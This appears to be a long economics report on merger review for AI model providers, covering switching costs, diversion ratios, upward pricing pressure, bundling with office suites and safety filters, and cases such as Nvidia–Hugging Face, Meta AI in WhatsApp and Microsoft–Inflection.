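The basic model of switching costs in *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) has two periods. Identical sellers can't commit to future prices, and a customer must pay a switching cost to change seller in the second period. The seller the customer chose first can then charge its rivals' cost plus the switching cost. All the sellers foresee this profit, so they compete it away through discounts in the first period.

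Suppose a provider spends $4 to serve a million tokens, and switching costs the customer $3 per million. In the second year, the provider charges $7. In the first year, competition pushes the price down to $1. The customer pays $8 over the two years, the same as without switching costs. If two of three identical providers merged, neither price would change, because two competitors are enough to keep the discount. If the only two providers merged, the merged company would not have to offer the discount.

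Things usually work less well than this. Low introductory prices can attract people who leave as soon as the offer ends, so providers may spend the money on marketing instead. A low first price also misleads buyers. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, gives the example of a cheap printer with expensive ink, which leads people to buy too good a printer and then use it too little. A start-up might similarly build a product that is profitable at an introductory price of $1 per million tokens but loses money when the price rises to $7.

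According to Klemperer, switching costs raise profits in most models, although he found little convincing evidence from real markets. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* challenges the result that switching costs raise profits, using a model based on data from packaged goods, where buyers are only partly locked in. OpenRouter's customers probably resemble those buyers more than a bank with a three-year contract does.

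When a provider must charge everyone the same price, it has more reason to cut that price to win new customers if it has few locked-in customers, because it gives up less revenue from them. In 2001 the UK Competition Commission blocked Lloyds TSB, a large bank, from buying Abbey National, which had only 5% of personal banking. Farrell and Klemperer explain that the Commission considered small banks particularly valuable competitors because switching costs and economies of scale made entry very hard.

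A diversion ratio based on market shares would miss the effect of losing a small provider that had been holding prices down. If a provider with 40% of the market bought one with 5%, the ratio would be 0.05 / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.08. At a 60% margin, GUPPI would be only about 5%.

Switching costs can often help a newcomer win customers who haven't chosen a provider yet, because established providers keep prices high for the customers they already have. Taking those existing customers is much harder. An AI model provider with a $3 billion training bill needs a lot of business, so its chances depend on how fast the market is growing.

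### Who leaves, and where they go

A diversion ratio describes customers who are close to leaving, so a customer who is almost certain to stay hardly affects it. *Win/Loss Data and Consumer Switching Costs* (Qiu, Sawada and Sheu, 2022), a US Justice Department discussion paper, shows this in a logit model where each customer's choice depends partly on their previous provider. A customer who chooses Firm A with probability s counts in proportion to s × (1 − s), so a customer with an even chance of choosing Firm A counts about 13 times as much as one who is 98% certain to choose it.

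Past switching can therefore be misleading. Suppose Firm A has 80 existing customers, and 20 new customers of the same size are choosing a provider. Each existing customer has a 90% chance of staying, a 2% chance of moving to Firm B and an 8% chance of moving elsewhere. Of those who leave, 20% go to Firm B, so the diversion ratio estimated from Firm A's records is 0.2.

The new customers are more interested in both firms. Each has a 40% chance of choosing Firm A, a 40% chance of choosing Firm B and a 20% chance of going elsewhere. If Firm A raises its price slightly, the model implies that 60% of its lost sales come from existing customers and 40% from new ones. Firm B gains a fifth of the first group and two thirds of the second. The diversion ratio is

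0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.39

With these numbers, an authority that relied on past departures would underestimate the merger's danger by about half. Qiu and colleagues show that the error can go in either direction. Experts or officials calculated ratios from past switching in several American merger investigations, including those of the health insurers Anthem and Cigna and the phone companies AT&T and T-Mobile. Qiu and colleagues' method can correct the ratio using the merging firms' records and every firm's market share in two consecutive periods. With the records alone, it gives a lower bound, which is close to the true ratio when switching costs are high. The method works less well when switching costs vary a lot between customers, as they probably do between hobbyists and banks.

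Chen and Schwartz (2016), in *Churn Versus Diversion in Antitrust*, show that when customers move because their circumstances have changed, switching can be greater between distant competitors than between close ones. A company that stops translating documents and starts writing software might move from a cheap general model to a coding specialist. That move is weak evidence of where it would have taken its translation work if the price had gone up.

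### What a new customer is worth

If customers tend to stay, winning one brings in more than a single year's margin. Let r be the fraction who stay from one year to the next and i the discount rate, which reduces the value of later income. With a constant yearly margin, starting now, a customer is worth

yearly margin × (1 + i) / (1 + i − r)

At 80% annual retention and a 10% discount rate, a customer is worth 1.1 / 0.3, or about 3.7 times one year's margin. At 90% retention, the multiple is 5.5. In the most loyal groups that Aubakirova and colleagues found, 40% of users remained after five months. If users kept leaving at the same monthly rate, 11% would remain after a year, and the multiple would be 1.1. An authority would need data on retention by provider, weighted by spending, to choose among these multiples.

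Suppose a customer buys a billion tokens a year at a margin of $6 per million. At 80% retention, the customer is worth $22,000. With a diversion ratio of 0.3, each customer that Firm A wins costs its merger partner an average of $6,600, compared with $1,800 if only one year's margin is counted. If the first year is sold at cost, the average loss is $4,800. The merger could therefore create a much stronger incentive to cut introductory discounts than the ordinary UPP calculation suggests.

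This adjustment applies only to temporary prices. If Firm A raises its price permanently, it also collects the increase for as long as its customers stay. All the gains and losses grow by the same multiple, so the balance between them doesn't change.

Long customer relationships also restrain the merged company from raising prices, because 70% of the customers who leave one of its products still leave the company, and it loses all their future margins. MacKay and Remer (2019), in *Consumer Inertia and Market Power*, find that concern about losing future profits can limit how much prices rise after a merger. They apply their model to a hypothetical merger of petrol retailers, and its predictions can differ considerably from those of a model that leaves out future profits.

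A provider that is short of cash may care less about future margins. Farrell and Klemperer cite evidence that American supermarket chains with the tightest finances raised their prices relative to other chains during recessions. Merging AI providers could therefore argue that a richer owner would let a struggling developer keep its discounts.

### One price or separate prices

The running example can show which customers pay more because of a merger. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 lots that Firm A sells each hour go to locked-in customers, who ignore small price changes. The other 400 go to customers who are still choosing a provider. Firm B's sales are split the same way.

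If each firm must charge all its customers the same price, the earlier calculation still holds and the merger raises the price from $10 to $11.29. The locked-in customers pay Firm A about $770 more an hour, which is 65% of the total loss to its customers, even though the diversion ratio contains no information about them.

Now suppose the firms can charge new and locked-in customers different prices, through negotiated contracts or introductory credits. With the same linear demand, and ignoring future margins, each firm charges new customers $7.88 before the merger and $8.71 after it. A locked-in customer pays the best competing offer plus the cost of moving, $4 per lot in this example. The results also depend on whether the customer has a good third option. In the last row of the table, Firm C makes the same offer as Firm B, but Firm C's model is worth $2 less per lot to the customer.

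| Customer of Firm A | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, if there is one price | $10.00 | $11.29 |
| New, with separate prices | $7.88 | $8.71 |
| Locked in, with another provider as good as Firm B | $11.88 | $11.88 |
| Locked in, with Firm C as the next best | $11.88 | $13.88 |

When providers charge different customers different prices, the merger most harms locked-in customers whose only alternative was Firm B. Other locked-in customers already pay more than they would under a single price, but the merger raises their prices further only if the remaining providers raise their introductory prices. An authority should therefore ask whether the firms can identify customers with few alternatives, and should review large contracts separately from posted API prices.

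### Safety when customers are slow to leave

After a security failure, locked-in customers may stay even if they are angry, but potential customers who are put off may be lost for years. Which effect is larger depends partly on how fast the market is growing.

Suppose Firm A sells a million lots a year at a margin of $6. An incident deters 30% of the customers choosing a provider that year, but they forget it by the next. Without switching costs, every customer chooses again each year, so Firm A loses 300,000 lots and $1.8 million. With 80% retention in a stable market, only customers who buy 200,000 lots a year are choosing when the incident happens. Firm A loses 30% of them, but each is worth about 3.7 years of margin, so the total loss is $1.32 million. Only $360,000 of that falls in the first year, so an impatient manager could easily ignore the loss.

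In a fast-growing market, customers who buy 400,000 lots a year might be choosing a provider. The incident would then cost $2.64 million, more than it would without switching costs. In this example, lock-in strengthens the incentive to invest in safety whenever new customers account for more than about 27% of sales. A merger weakens that incentive in both the fast-growing and the stable market. If 30% of the discouraged customers choose Firm B instead, the merged company's loss in the stable market falls from $1.32 million to about $920,000.

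There is some evidence that customers consider safety when choosing a model. In a 2024 survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 46% of organisations cited security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model, slightly more than the 44% that cited price (quoted in Willison, 2024). A buyer who expects to stay with a provider for years has good reason to examine its safety record first, which gives providers a reason to build a good one.

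Farrell and Klemperer note that a seller can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as well as high prices, and that fixing the price doesn't solve the problem if the contract can't specify quality. A bank that fixes its token price for three years would therefore also want prompt notice of security incidents and a right to leave after a serious one.

### How a merger changes the cost of moving

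A merged provider may retire one of its models to save on training and support. That model's customers then have to test a replacement anyway, so it is briefly easier for them to switch to another provider.

Suppose a bank uses Firm B's model and could save $150,000 over its contract by moving to Firm C. Testing a new model costs $200,000, so the bank stays. If Firms A and B merge and retire Firm B's model, the bank must spend $200,000 to move to either Firm A or Firm C, so it chooses Firm C. But the merged company could offer a tool that converts the bank's prompts and cuts the cost of moving to Firm A to $40,000. Moving to Firm C would then cost $160,000 more than moving to Firm A, which exceeds the $150,000 saving, so the bank would stay with the merged company.

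A tool that makes it easier to move between the merged company's models saves a bank money, but it also steers customers towards the merger partner. If the company keeps both models on sale, more of the customers who leave one will go to the other. If the diversion ratio (the share of departing customers who make this switch) rose from 0.3 to 0.4, the gross upward pricing pressure index (GUPPI) would increase from 18% to 24%. Diversion ratios measured before the merger would not include this increase.

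MacKay and Remer find that prices can depend heavily on whether a merged firm keeps separate brands or combines them. The price analysis should therefore cover the firms' plans for retiring and combining models. It should also cover any plan to stop supporting common interfaces, because that would make it harder for customers to switch to another provider but no harder to move between the merged company's models.

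### What portability rules reach

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud and similar data-processing services the right to switch providers. Providers can require at most two months' notice, and they must normally complete the move within 30 days and hand over the customer's exportable data. From 12 January 2027, they may not charge for switching. These rules probably cover a model sold as part of a cloud platform, but it is less clear whether they cover a stand-alone model API.

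The rules reduce some switching costs much more than others. Exportable data includes a customer's inputs and outputs, so a company should be able to take its prompts, logs and training examples. The law excludes the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property, an exclusion that probably covers the parameters of a fine-tuned closed model. It also doesn't make an old prompt work on a new model or shorten a security review. Providers can still charge penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, so committed spending can still strongly discourage switching. EU data protection law separately gives individuals the right to take personal data they have supplied, which should include much of a chat history.

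Portability can lower prices when it removes the main obstacle to switching. Farrell and Klemperer cite a study of American toll-free numbers, which found that the largest phone company cut its prices substantially once customers could keep their numbers when they switched. A phone number works the same way on any network, but an AI customer who exports every prompt still has to find out which ones fail on the new model. The Data Act alone is therefore unlikely to lower a merged provider's prices as much.

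## Where bundling changes the analysis

Many people get an AI model as part of something else they pay for, such as an office suite, a cloud contract or a phone. A model sold this way may have no price of its own, so a competition authority has no ordinary diversion ratio to measure. If a merger joins a model to a complementary product, the merged company may lose both sales when a customer leaves, which pushes prices down. But the same bundle can keep out a competitor that sells only a model.

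### How bundled models reach customers

Until January 2025, a business on Google's standard Workspace plan paid $12 per user per month for email and office software, and another $20 if it wanted the Gemini assistant. Google then included Gemini in the plan, stopped selling it separately and raised the plan's price to $14. Customers who had bought Gemini saved $18, and everyone else paid $2 more for an assistant they had chosen not to buy.

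Microsoft sells its full Copilot assistant for office work as a paid extra, but many business licences include a simpler version, Copilot Chat, at no extra charge, as an anonymous provider of AI services (2026) pointed out to the CMA. In May 2026 the CMA began investigating whether bundling, default settings and poor compatibility limit customers' choice of business software. On 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", which could lead to rules on bundles and compatibility (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). It must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026).

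Cloud contracts usually price the model per token, but model use can count towards a customer's committed spending. Suppose a firm has promised a cloud company $1 million a year and expects to use only $800,000. The next $200,000 of model use through that cloud costs the firm nothing extra, so another seller could compete on price only by offering its model for free.

For AI on phones, the manufacturer is often the customer who chooses the model. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would power a new version of Apple's assistant, Siri. People who buy the phone see no price for the model, but Apple negotiates one, so its second choice of provider matters in the same way as the bank's in the earlier example. Messaging companies can avoid this negotiation by supplying their own assistant, as Meta does with Meta AI in WhatsApp.

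### Why a bundled model has no ordinary diversion ratio

If a model has no separate price, an analyst can consider a rise in the price of the whole bundle, but the result mostly reflects competition between bundles.

Suppose Firm A sells its model only inside a $30 office suite, while Firm B sells a stand-alone subscription for $20. Firm A raises the suite's price by $1 and 100 customers leave. Of these, 80 move to another suite that has its own model, and 20 switch to free software. Only 5 of those 20 also subscribe to Firm B, so the diversion ratio from Firm A to Firm B is 0.05. The two models could still be very close substitutes, because people choose an office suite mainly for its email and documents.

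A better test is to make the included model slightly worse. If Firm A tightens the usage limit, it might save $30 a month in serving costs. Two customers cancel the suite, which costs Firm A $40 at a margin of $20 each. Ten others keep the suite and also subscribe to Firm B, which earns $12 on each of them. Firm A alone would be $10 worse off, so it leaves the limit unchanged. A merged company would also collect the $120 from the new subscriptions and come out $110 ahead. The merger therefore makes the included model worse, even though the prices of the suite and the subscription stay the same.

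An authority could estimate this from how customers responded to past changes in usage limits. It would need to count customers who added a second product as well as those who left, because those ten customers do not appear in cancellation records.

When both merging firms sell complete suites, the ordinary method works again if it is applied to the suite as a whole, using the margin on everything in the bundle and the diversion ratio between the two bundles. Customers are often strongly locked in to their suite, though, since few companies will move ten years of email and documents to get a better model.

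### UPP when a model helps to sell another product

Suppose some of Firm A's customers also use an office suite that works especially well with its model. If the model becomes more expensive, some of them will drop both. Let E be the number of suite sales lost for each sale the model loses, and write pS and cS for the suite's price and incremental cost, both measured per million tokens of model use. A merger that brings the two models and the suite under one owner changes the pressure on the model's price to

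UPP = D × (pB − cB) − E × (pS − cS) − cost saving

The second term is new. It is the margin the company loses when customers also drop the suite.

In the running example, the first term is still $1.80. If 10% of the customers who leave also drop a suite that earns $20 per million tokens of model use, the second term is 0.1 × $20, or $2. With no cost saving, UPP falls from $1.80 to −$0.20, so the merged company would have a slight incentive to cut the model's price. The two terms cancel when 9% of the departing customers drop the suite.

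The second term belongs in the calculation only if the merger joins the model to the suite. If Firm A already owned the suite, it took those lost suite sales into account when it set the model's price at $10, so the merger with Firm B adds only the $1.80. The merging firms could easily present the suite's margin as a benefit of the deal, even though customers were getting that benefit before the merger.

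The sign can also go the other way. If Firm B owns the suite, some customers who leave Firm A's model may move to Firm B's model and take up the suite at the same time. Each of them is then worth more to the merged company. The pressure on the price of Firm A's model depends on who owned the suite and what departing customers do:

| Owner of the suite before the merger | What 10% of departing customers do | UPP on Firm A's model |
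|---|---|---|
| A company outside the merger | Drop the suite | +$1.80 |
| Firm A | Drop the suite | +$1.80 |
| Firm B | Drop the suite | −$0.20 |
| Firm B | Take up the suite | +$3.80 |

The authority has to repeat the calculation for Firm B's model. If Firm A owns the suite, for example, the suite's margin can affect the price of Firm B's model but not the price of Firm A's.

For an office suite, 10% seems high, since few companies would replace their email system because a model had become slightly more expensive. At 2%, UPP would be +$1.40, and most of the original pressure would remain. The fraction could be higher for cloud services, since a developer that moves to another cloud for its model may move its databases too. No published estimates appear to exist for either case.

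Even where the merger joins the products, an authority would ask whether a contract could have done the same. Firm A and the suite's owner could agree on a joint discount and share the revenue. If they would have done that without the merger, the fall in price is not a benefit of the merger. Contracts are an imperfect substitute, though, because each company still has some reason to raise its own price at the other's expense.

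A negative UPP is also weak evidence about what customers who want only the model would pay. The merged company could discount the bundle and charge more for the model on its own. A start-up that uses another company's office software would then pay more, even if the average price fell.

### How a bundle keeps out a rival

Suppose an employer values Firm B's model at $25 a month per worker, and the model costs $20. If the employer's office suite already includes a model worth $15 a month, Firm B's model adds only $10 of value, less than its price, so the employer won't buy it. Firm B might still win the contract if the employer could drop the included model and save $15, but bundles usually don't offer that refund.

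*Bundling as an Entry Barrier* (Nalebuff, 2004) showed why a company with market power in two products would choose to bundle them. Bundling makes entry harder for a rival that has only one of the products and lets the company defend both without charging a low price for each.

Suppose one company sells both an office suite and an AI model, and neither costs anything to supply. There are 1,000 customers, whose values for each product are spread evenly between $0 and $20 a month. How much a customer values one product is unrelated to how much they value the other. If a rival enters with an equally good model, the company does not change its prices.

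| How the company sells | Its revenue before entry | Rival's revenue after entry | Company's revenue after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately, at $10 each | $10,000 | Almost $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Only as a bundle, at $20 | $10,000 | About $2,960 | About $5,560 |

When the company sells the products separately, the rival charges just under $10 and takes all 500 model customers. Against the bundle, the rival can win customers who value the suite highly only by charging very little, so its best price is $6.67. If the rival needs $4,000 a month to cover its training costs, it can enter against separate products but not against the bundle. The company gives up nothing by bundling, and if the rival enters anyway, the company still earns more from the bundle than it would have from the suite alone.

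Bundling can exclude an outside rival by leaving it with too few customers to cover its fixed costs. The low bundle price that benefits customers in the first year may also drive the rival out, and prices may rise only after it has gone. Upward pricing pressure (UPP) measures unilateral price effects, not exclusion, so a merger could have a UPP of −$0.20 and still do harm.

The argument that bundling shuts out rivals is weaker for AI than for ordinary software because models are expensive to run. Giving every office worker a model wastes money on those who get little from it. Companies that bundle models therefore tend to include a light version or a tight usage limit, and heavy users such as programmers still have reason to pay for something better. A rival can also supply models for the bundle, as Anthropic did in September 2025 when Microsoft began offering its models inside Copilot alongside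 OpenAI's.

When two evenly matched companies each sell a suite with a model, bundling tends to make them compete harder on price, because losing a customer means losing the sale of the whole bundle. The danger to competition is greatest when one company is clearly stronger in the product bundled with the model, so the merging companies' positions in office software, cloud services or messaging are at least as important to the merger review as their share of tokens.

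Economists disagree about how far to trust economic models of bundling in real cases. *Does Economics Provide a Reliable Guide to Regulating Commodity Bundling by Firms?* (Kobayashi 2005) surveys this literature. A competition authority would want evidence that a particular rival has lost customers it would have won without the bundle, and that those losses threaten its ability to train its next model.

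### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open-weight models and data, for $12.9 billion. The US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt its rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The platform has more than 3 million models, 18 million developers and 200,000 companies, according to a Taiwanese news report (方, 2026, *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*).

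A diversion ratio between models would be of little use in assessing this deal. Nvidia publishes open-weight models, but anyone can download those and most of the models on Hugging Face for free, so there is hardly any price to raise. The deal could instead damage competition between chips, or between the cloud services that run on them.

If Nvidia let the platform's software tools work less well on competitors' chips, some users would cancel their subscriptions, which might cost the platform $5 million a year. If Nvidia earned $20,000 on each processor, it would need to sell only 250 more a year to make up for that. These numbers are invented, but they show why the Justice Department would need to know how many chip buyers depend on the platform's tools, and how many of those would move to Nvidia if the tools stopped supporting other chips properly.

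Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and to support other companies' chips and clouds. It also has a commercial reason to help open-weight models, because cheap models that many firms can host increase demand for processors. In UPP terms, models complement its chips. The deal could therefore strengthen open-weight competition against closed models, which is roughly how Nvidia has presented it. But Nvidia gains much less when customers run an open-weight model on someone else's chips, so it could promote open-weight models in general and still favour the ones that work best on its own hardware.

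Developers can copy open-weight models to another site, which limits how badly a new owner could treat developers. But a replacement site would also have to do something harder than moving the models: attract the users and rebuild the tools, discussions and download records that help people choose among 3 million models.

The inquiry also covers bundling in Nvidia's existing business. Officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers larger chip allocations if they also bought its networking equipment and processors designed by Groq, a chip start-up whose technology it licensed (鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*). When chips are scarce, a larger allocation can work like a bundle discount that would not appear in any price list.

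By late October 2026, the Justice Department had not publicly issued a second request, a formal demand for documents that extends a US merger review. Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. It was also discussing whether to take over Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, or make a larger investment in it. If Nvidia bought both companies, it would own an important distribution channel and one of the developers competing for attention on it.

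### The case against Meta AI in WhatsApp

When companies bundle products without merging, competition authorities have to rely on the rules against abuse of a dominant position. In July 2025 the Italian Competition Authority (2025) opened an investigation into Meta, which had installed Meta AI in WhatsApp that March without users asking for it and built it into the search bar. The authority was concerned that Meta could bring its existing users into a new market without having to win them on merit, and that users might become locked in as the assistant learned about them.

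Meta went further in October 2025, when it changed its terms to ban competing general-purpose assistants from the interface that businesses use to reach people on WhatsApp. In March 2026 it let them back in for a fee, which the European Commission considered equivalent in practice to the ban. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

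The Italian authority closed its own case that month because the Commission had extended its investigation to Italy. In its full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified keeping them out (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order can last up to three years and is not a final finding that Meta broke the law. The main investigation has no legal deadline.

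The order gives rivals access but leaves Meta AI in the search bar. A user who wants another assistant still has to find it, and most people probably won't bother for a quick question.

A merger could make this kind of exclusion more profitable. Suppose that for every 100 people who lose a rival assistant on WhatsApp, 20 turn to Meta AI and 15 to a separate app owned by Firm B. Blocking the rival would gain Meta 20 users, or 35 if it had bought Firm B. Diversion ratios are still useful here, but they have to measure where the excluded rival's users go, rather than where the merging firms' users go.

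### Safety tools sold with the model

Business customers often add safety tools to a model, such as guardrails, which are filters that check requests and answers, and monitoring tools, which record what an AI agent does and flag strange behavior. Cloud companies and model providers include their own versions, while independent suppliers sell tools that work with models from several providers.

There are good reasons to buy both from one company. A provider can let its filter use the model's internal activity, which an outside supplier of filters for a closed model normally cannot see. It can test every new model with the filter before release. Responsibility is also clearer. If an agent leaks a customer's files, an independent supplier can blame the model and the model's provider can blame the filter, but a company that sold both has nobody else to point to. (The contract may still limit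 what it has to pay.)

Bundling can also strengthen the incentive to invest in safety, for the same reason that it can lower prices. Firm A's defence against prompt injection costs $1 million. It was worth $1.2 million before the merger and $840,000 afterwards at unchanged prices. Suppose the merger also joins the model to the suite, and one in ten of the additional model sales brings a suite sale with a $20 margin. That adds $400,000 and raises the project's value to $1.24 million, so the company goes ahead. As with prices, this counts in the merger's favour only if the suite and the model had different owners before.

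The main harm from bundling is to independent suppliers. Suppose one of them earns 4 cents for every million tokens its filter checks. It checks 30 trillion tokens a year and earns $1.2 million, which covers the $1 million it spends on research. Firm B's customers account for 8 trillion of those tokens. After the merger, Firm A's filter comes free with Firm B's model, so those customers stop paying the supplier. Its income falls to $880,000, which no longer covers its research, and it closes. Customers of every other provider then lose the filter too.

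An outside filter can add more protection than the model provider's own filter, even if the provider's filter is better overall. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempted attacks get past the model's own training. An outside filter that stops 90% of those lets 5 through. The provider's filter might stop 95% of attacks in general but only 70% of those 50, letting 15 through, because the same people built both the model and the filter and overlooked the same weaknesses. Buyers should therefore ask how well a filter stops attacks that have already got past the model. The provider's filter could still do better on this measure because it has better access to the model.

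Bundling a model with a safety filter makes the model's own safety harder to test. If a provider reports only how often the two together stop an attack, a buyer can't tell whether the model is safe or the filter is stopping most of the attacks. This matters to a customer that plans to turn the filter off because it blocks legitimate requests, as a vaccine laboratory might. Providers could solve much of this by publishing results with the filter on and off, and by letting customers connect outside tools on the same terms as the provider's own tools.

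The security companies Palo Alto Networks and Check Point acquired two independent suppliers, Protect AI and Lakera respectively, in 2025. Neither buyer competes with the leading AI model providers, so both still have a reason to make the tools work with every model. OpenAI's agreement in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses, is harder to assess because developers had used Promptfoo to compare models from different providers, including OpenAI's. The deal would have little effect on a calculation of diversion between models, even if it made safety harder for customers to judge.

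## How competition authorities have judged AI deals and could judge the next one

Authorities have reviewed several AI deals, but there appears to be no decision yet on a merger of two leading AI model providers. The most useful precedent is Microsoft's hiring of nearly all the staff of Inflection, a chatbot developer, in 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that this counted as a merger, then cleared it because Inflection put little pressure on its rivals. Under existing guidelines, an authority can treat weaker customer-facing safety as a loss of quality, but proving that loss in a real case would be harder.

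### What the guidelines say about close competitors

The US Justice Department and the FTC issued their current merger guidelines in December 2023, and FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson told staff in February 2025 that they remained in effect. An administration can replace them, and they don't bind the courts, which apply the Clayton Act. The guidelines give the agencies two main ways to challenge a merger of Firms A and B. One uses a concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares. The agencies presume harm if the merged firm has more than 30% of the market and the merger adds more than 100 points to the index. A merger of two firms with a quarter of the market each would add 2 × 25 × 25 = 1,250 points.

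The other way to challenge a merger requires no market share threshold. It appears under the heading "Mergers Can Violate the Law When They Eliminate Substantial Competition Between Firms", and authorities can support it with evidence that customers switch between the two firms. It would suit a merger of two AI providers that specialize in coding and have small shares of all AI use.

The British approach is closest to the reasoning behind upward pricing pressure. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes a unilateral effect as a merged firm becoming able "profitably to raise prices or degrade non-price aspects of its competitive offering". When products differ, the CMA rates rivals from strong to weak instead of debating which ones are in the market.

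The European Commission adopted new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026 to replace separate texts from 2004 and 2008, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). In its summary of the April draft, the European Commission (2026) gives "innovation, sustainability, resilience, privacy and diversity" as examples of what firms compete on besides price. Privacy covers much of data protection. Resistance to prompt injection isn't on the list, so it would probably have to count as quality.

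The draft also treated high profit margins and low sensitivity to price as signs of market power. This could count against AI model providers, whose margins are high partly because training is a fixed cost.

McDermott's *A new era for EU merger control* describes a new provision in the draft that protects some purchases of small innovators. It applies when one firm's research project overlaps with the other's existing business. Such a deal is unlikely to raise concerns if the merged firm has no more than 40% of the market and at least three competitors have independent research projects. A provider with a 25% share could probably use this provision to buy a start-up with a new defence against prompt injection, but two providers with 25% each could not use it to merge because their combined share would exceed 40%.

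The Commission approved more than 99% of the deals it reviewed over the past ten years, and 95% without conditions, The Brussels Times reported.

### Which deals an authority can review

Competition authorities can usually review a merger only if the companies' revenue exceeds certain thresholds. For the European Commission, at least two of the companies must each have annual sales of more than €100 million in the EU, among other conditions. An AI developer can have excellent researchers but too few sales to meet such thresholds. To cover such cases, Germany also has a threshold based on the value of the deal, which applies to some purchases above €400 million.

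Authorities found another way to review Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software divides processors among AI jobs. The deal was too small for the normal EU and Italian thresholds, but Italy used a power to call in smaller deals and passed the case to the Commission. The Commission examined whether Nvidia could make its chips work badly with competing software, found that customers had credible alternatives, and cleared the deal without conditions in December 2024. Nvidia challenged the referral in court, so companies cannot be sure which deals can be reviewed this way.

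British law gives the CMA more freedom to review mergers. A deal that fails the revenue test can still qualify under the "share of supply" test if the merging firms together supply at least 25% of a product in the UK. The CMA can use any reasonable description of that product. It needed this test for the Inflection deal because Inflection's revenue was too low to meet the revenue test.

### Why hiring a team counted as a merger

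Inflection released its chatbot, Pi, in May 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring. Inflection kept Pi, its intellectual property and its name.

Microsoft argued that its deal with Inflection was ordinary recruitment. It said that each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer that did not depend on anyone else accepting, and that the licence only protected the new staff from lawsuits. In its view, it had acquired "factors of production", as if it had bought equipment, and Inflection still controlled Pi's future.

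The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which British law defines as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". It looked for economic continuity, meaning that the activity carries on under a new owner, and asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately. It concluded that Microsoft had, because the team arrived with shared know-how, established projects and its own ways of working, and continued its consumer AI work inside Microsoft.

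The authority also said that the team's know-how could have been enough even without the licence. Models go out of date quickly, so it saw the people who develop them as the core of the business. In Britain, a provider that hired a rival's whole safety and research staff could therefore still face a merger review, even if it left behind a company with a few old models.

The CMA assessed the 25% threshold separately, using visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. The combined share was 60% to 70%, with Pi adding 0 to 5 percentage points and ChatGPT accounting for nearly all of the total. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it material influence over OpenAI. Copilot and Pi alone could not have reached 25% on this measure.

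### How close a rival Inflection was

The CMA examined two possible harms, one in consumer chatbots and one in the supply of models to businesses. It relied on four kinds of evidence:

- **Usage.** Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by visits from the UK and was much smaller than the ninth. Its share stayed flat from January to April 2024 while many rivals' traffic grew.
- **Internal documents.** Microsoft regularly tracked several competitors but seldom mentioned Inflection, and nothing showed it responding to Inflection's plans.
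- **Competitors.** Some called Inflection one of many AI firms, and others knew too little about it to comment.
- **Potential business customers.** Inflection had only begun to develop a service for businesses. Those the authority contacted found nothing in it that made it stand out.

Inflection's main selling point was emotional intelligence, the ability to respond to a user's mood. Its chatbot, Pi, was roughly comparable to many competitors in general ability, so this feature might have made it an important rival despite its size. But there was no objective way to measure emotional intelligence. Several rivals said that other chatbots had similar abilities or that accuracy, price, speed, safety and security mattered too. The CMA concluded that competitors could copy Inflection's features if users came to value them.

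The UK's Competition and Markets Authority cleared Microsoft's deal with Inflection in September 2024 because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition, now or later. The authority could have found harm to innovation without showing that Inflection's future products would have succeeded.

The authority did not calculate diversion ratios, and Pi was free, so the price formula would have been of little use. A rough calculation shows why the direction of switching matters. Suppose Microsoft and OpenAI had 65% of visits and Pi had 0.5%. If users switched in proportion to these shares, about 65% of the people who left Pi would go to ChatGPT or Copilot, but only 1.4% of those who left ChatGPT and Copilot would go to Pi. The merger could make it profitable to neglect Pi, but it would barely change the incentive to improve ChatGPT.

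In August 2024 Inflection announced a limit on free messages for Pi's users, saying it wanted to reduce the strain on its processors while it developed its business product. The timing suggests that losing the team contributed to the limit, though Inflection might have imposed it to save money even if the team had stayed.

The decision does not analyse safety separately, but its questions about emotional intelligence could equally be asked about a safety feature. An authority could ask whether customers chose a provider because of the feature and whether rivals had improved their own models in response. A safety feature that every rival could copy in a month would be a weak reason to block a merger, unless the firm that developed it regularly came up with the next one.

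### Reviews of investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral

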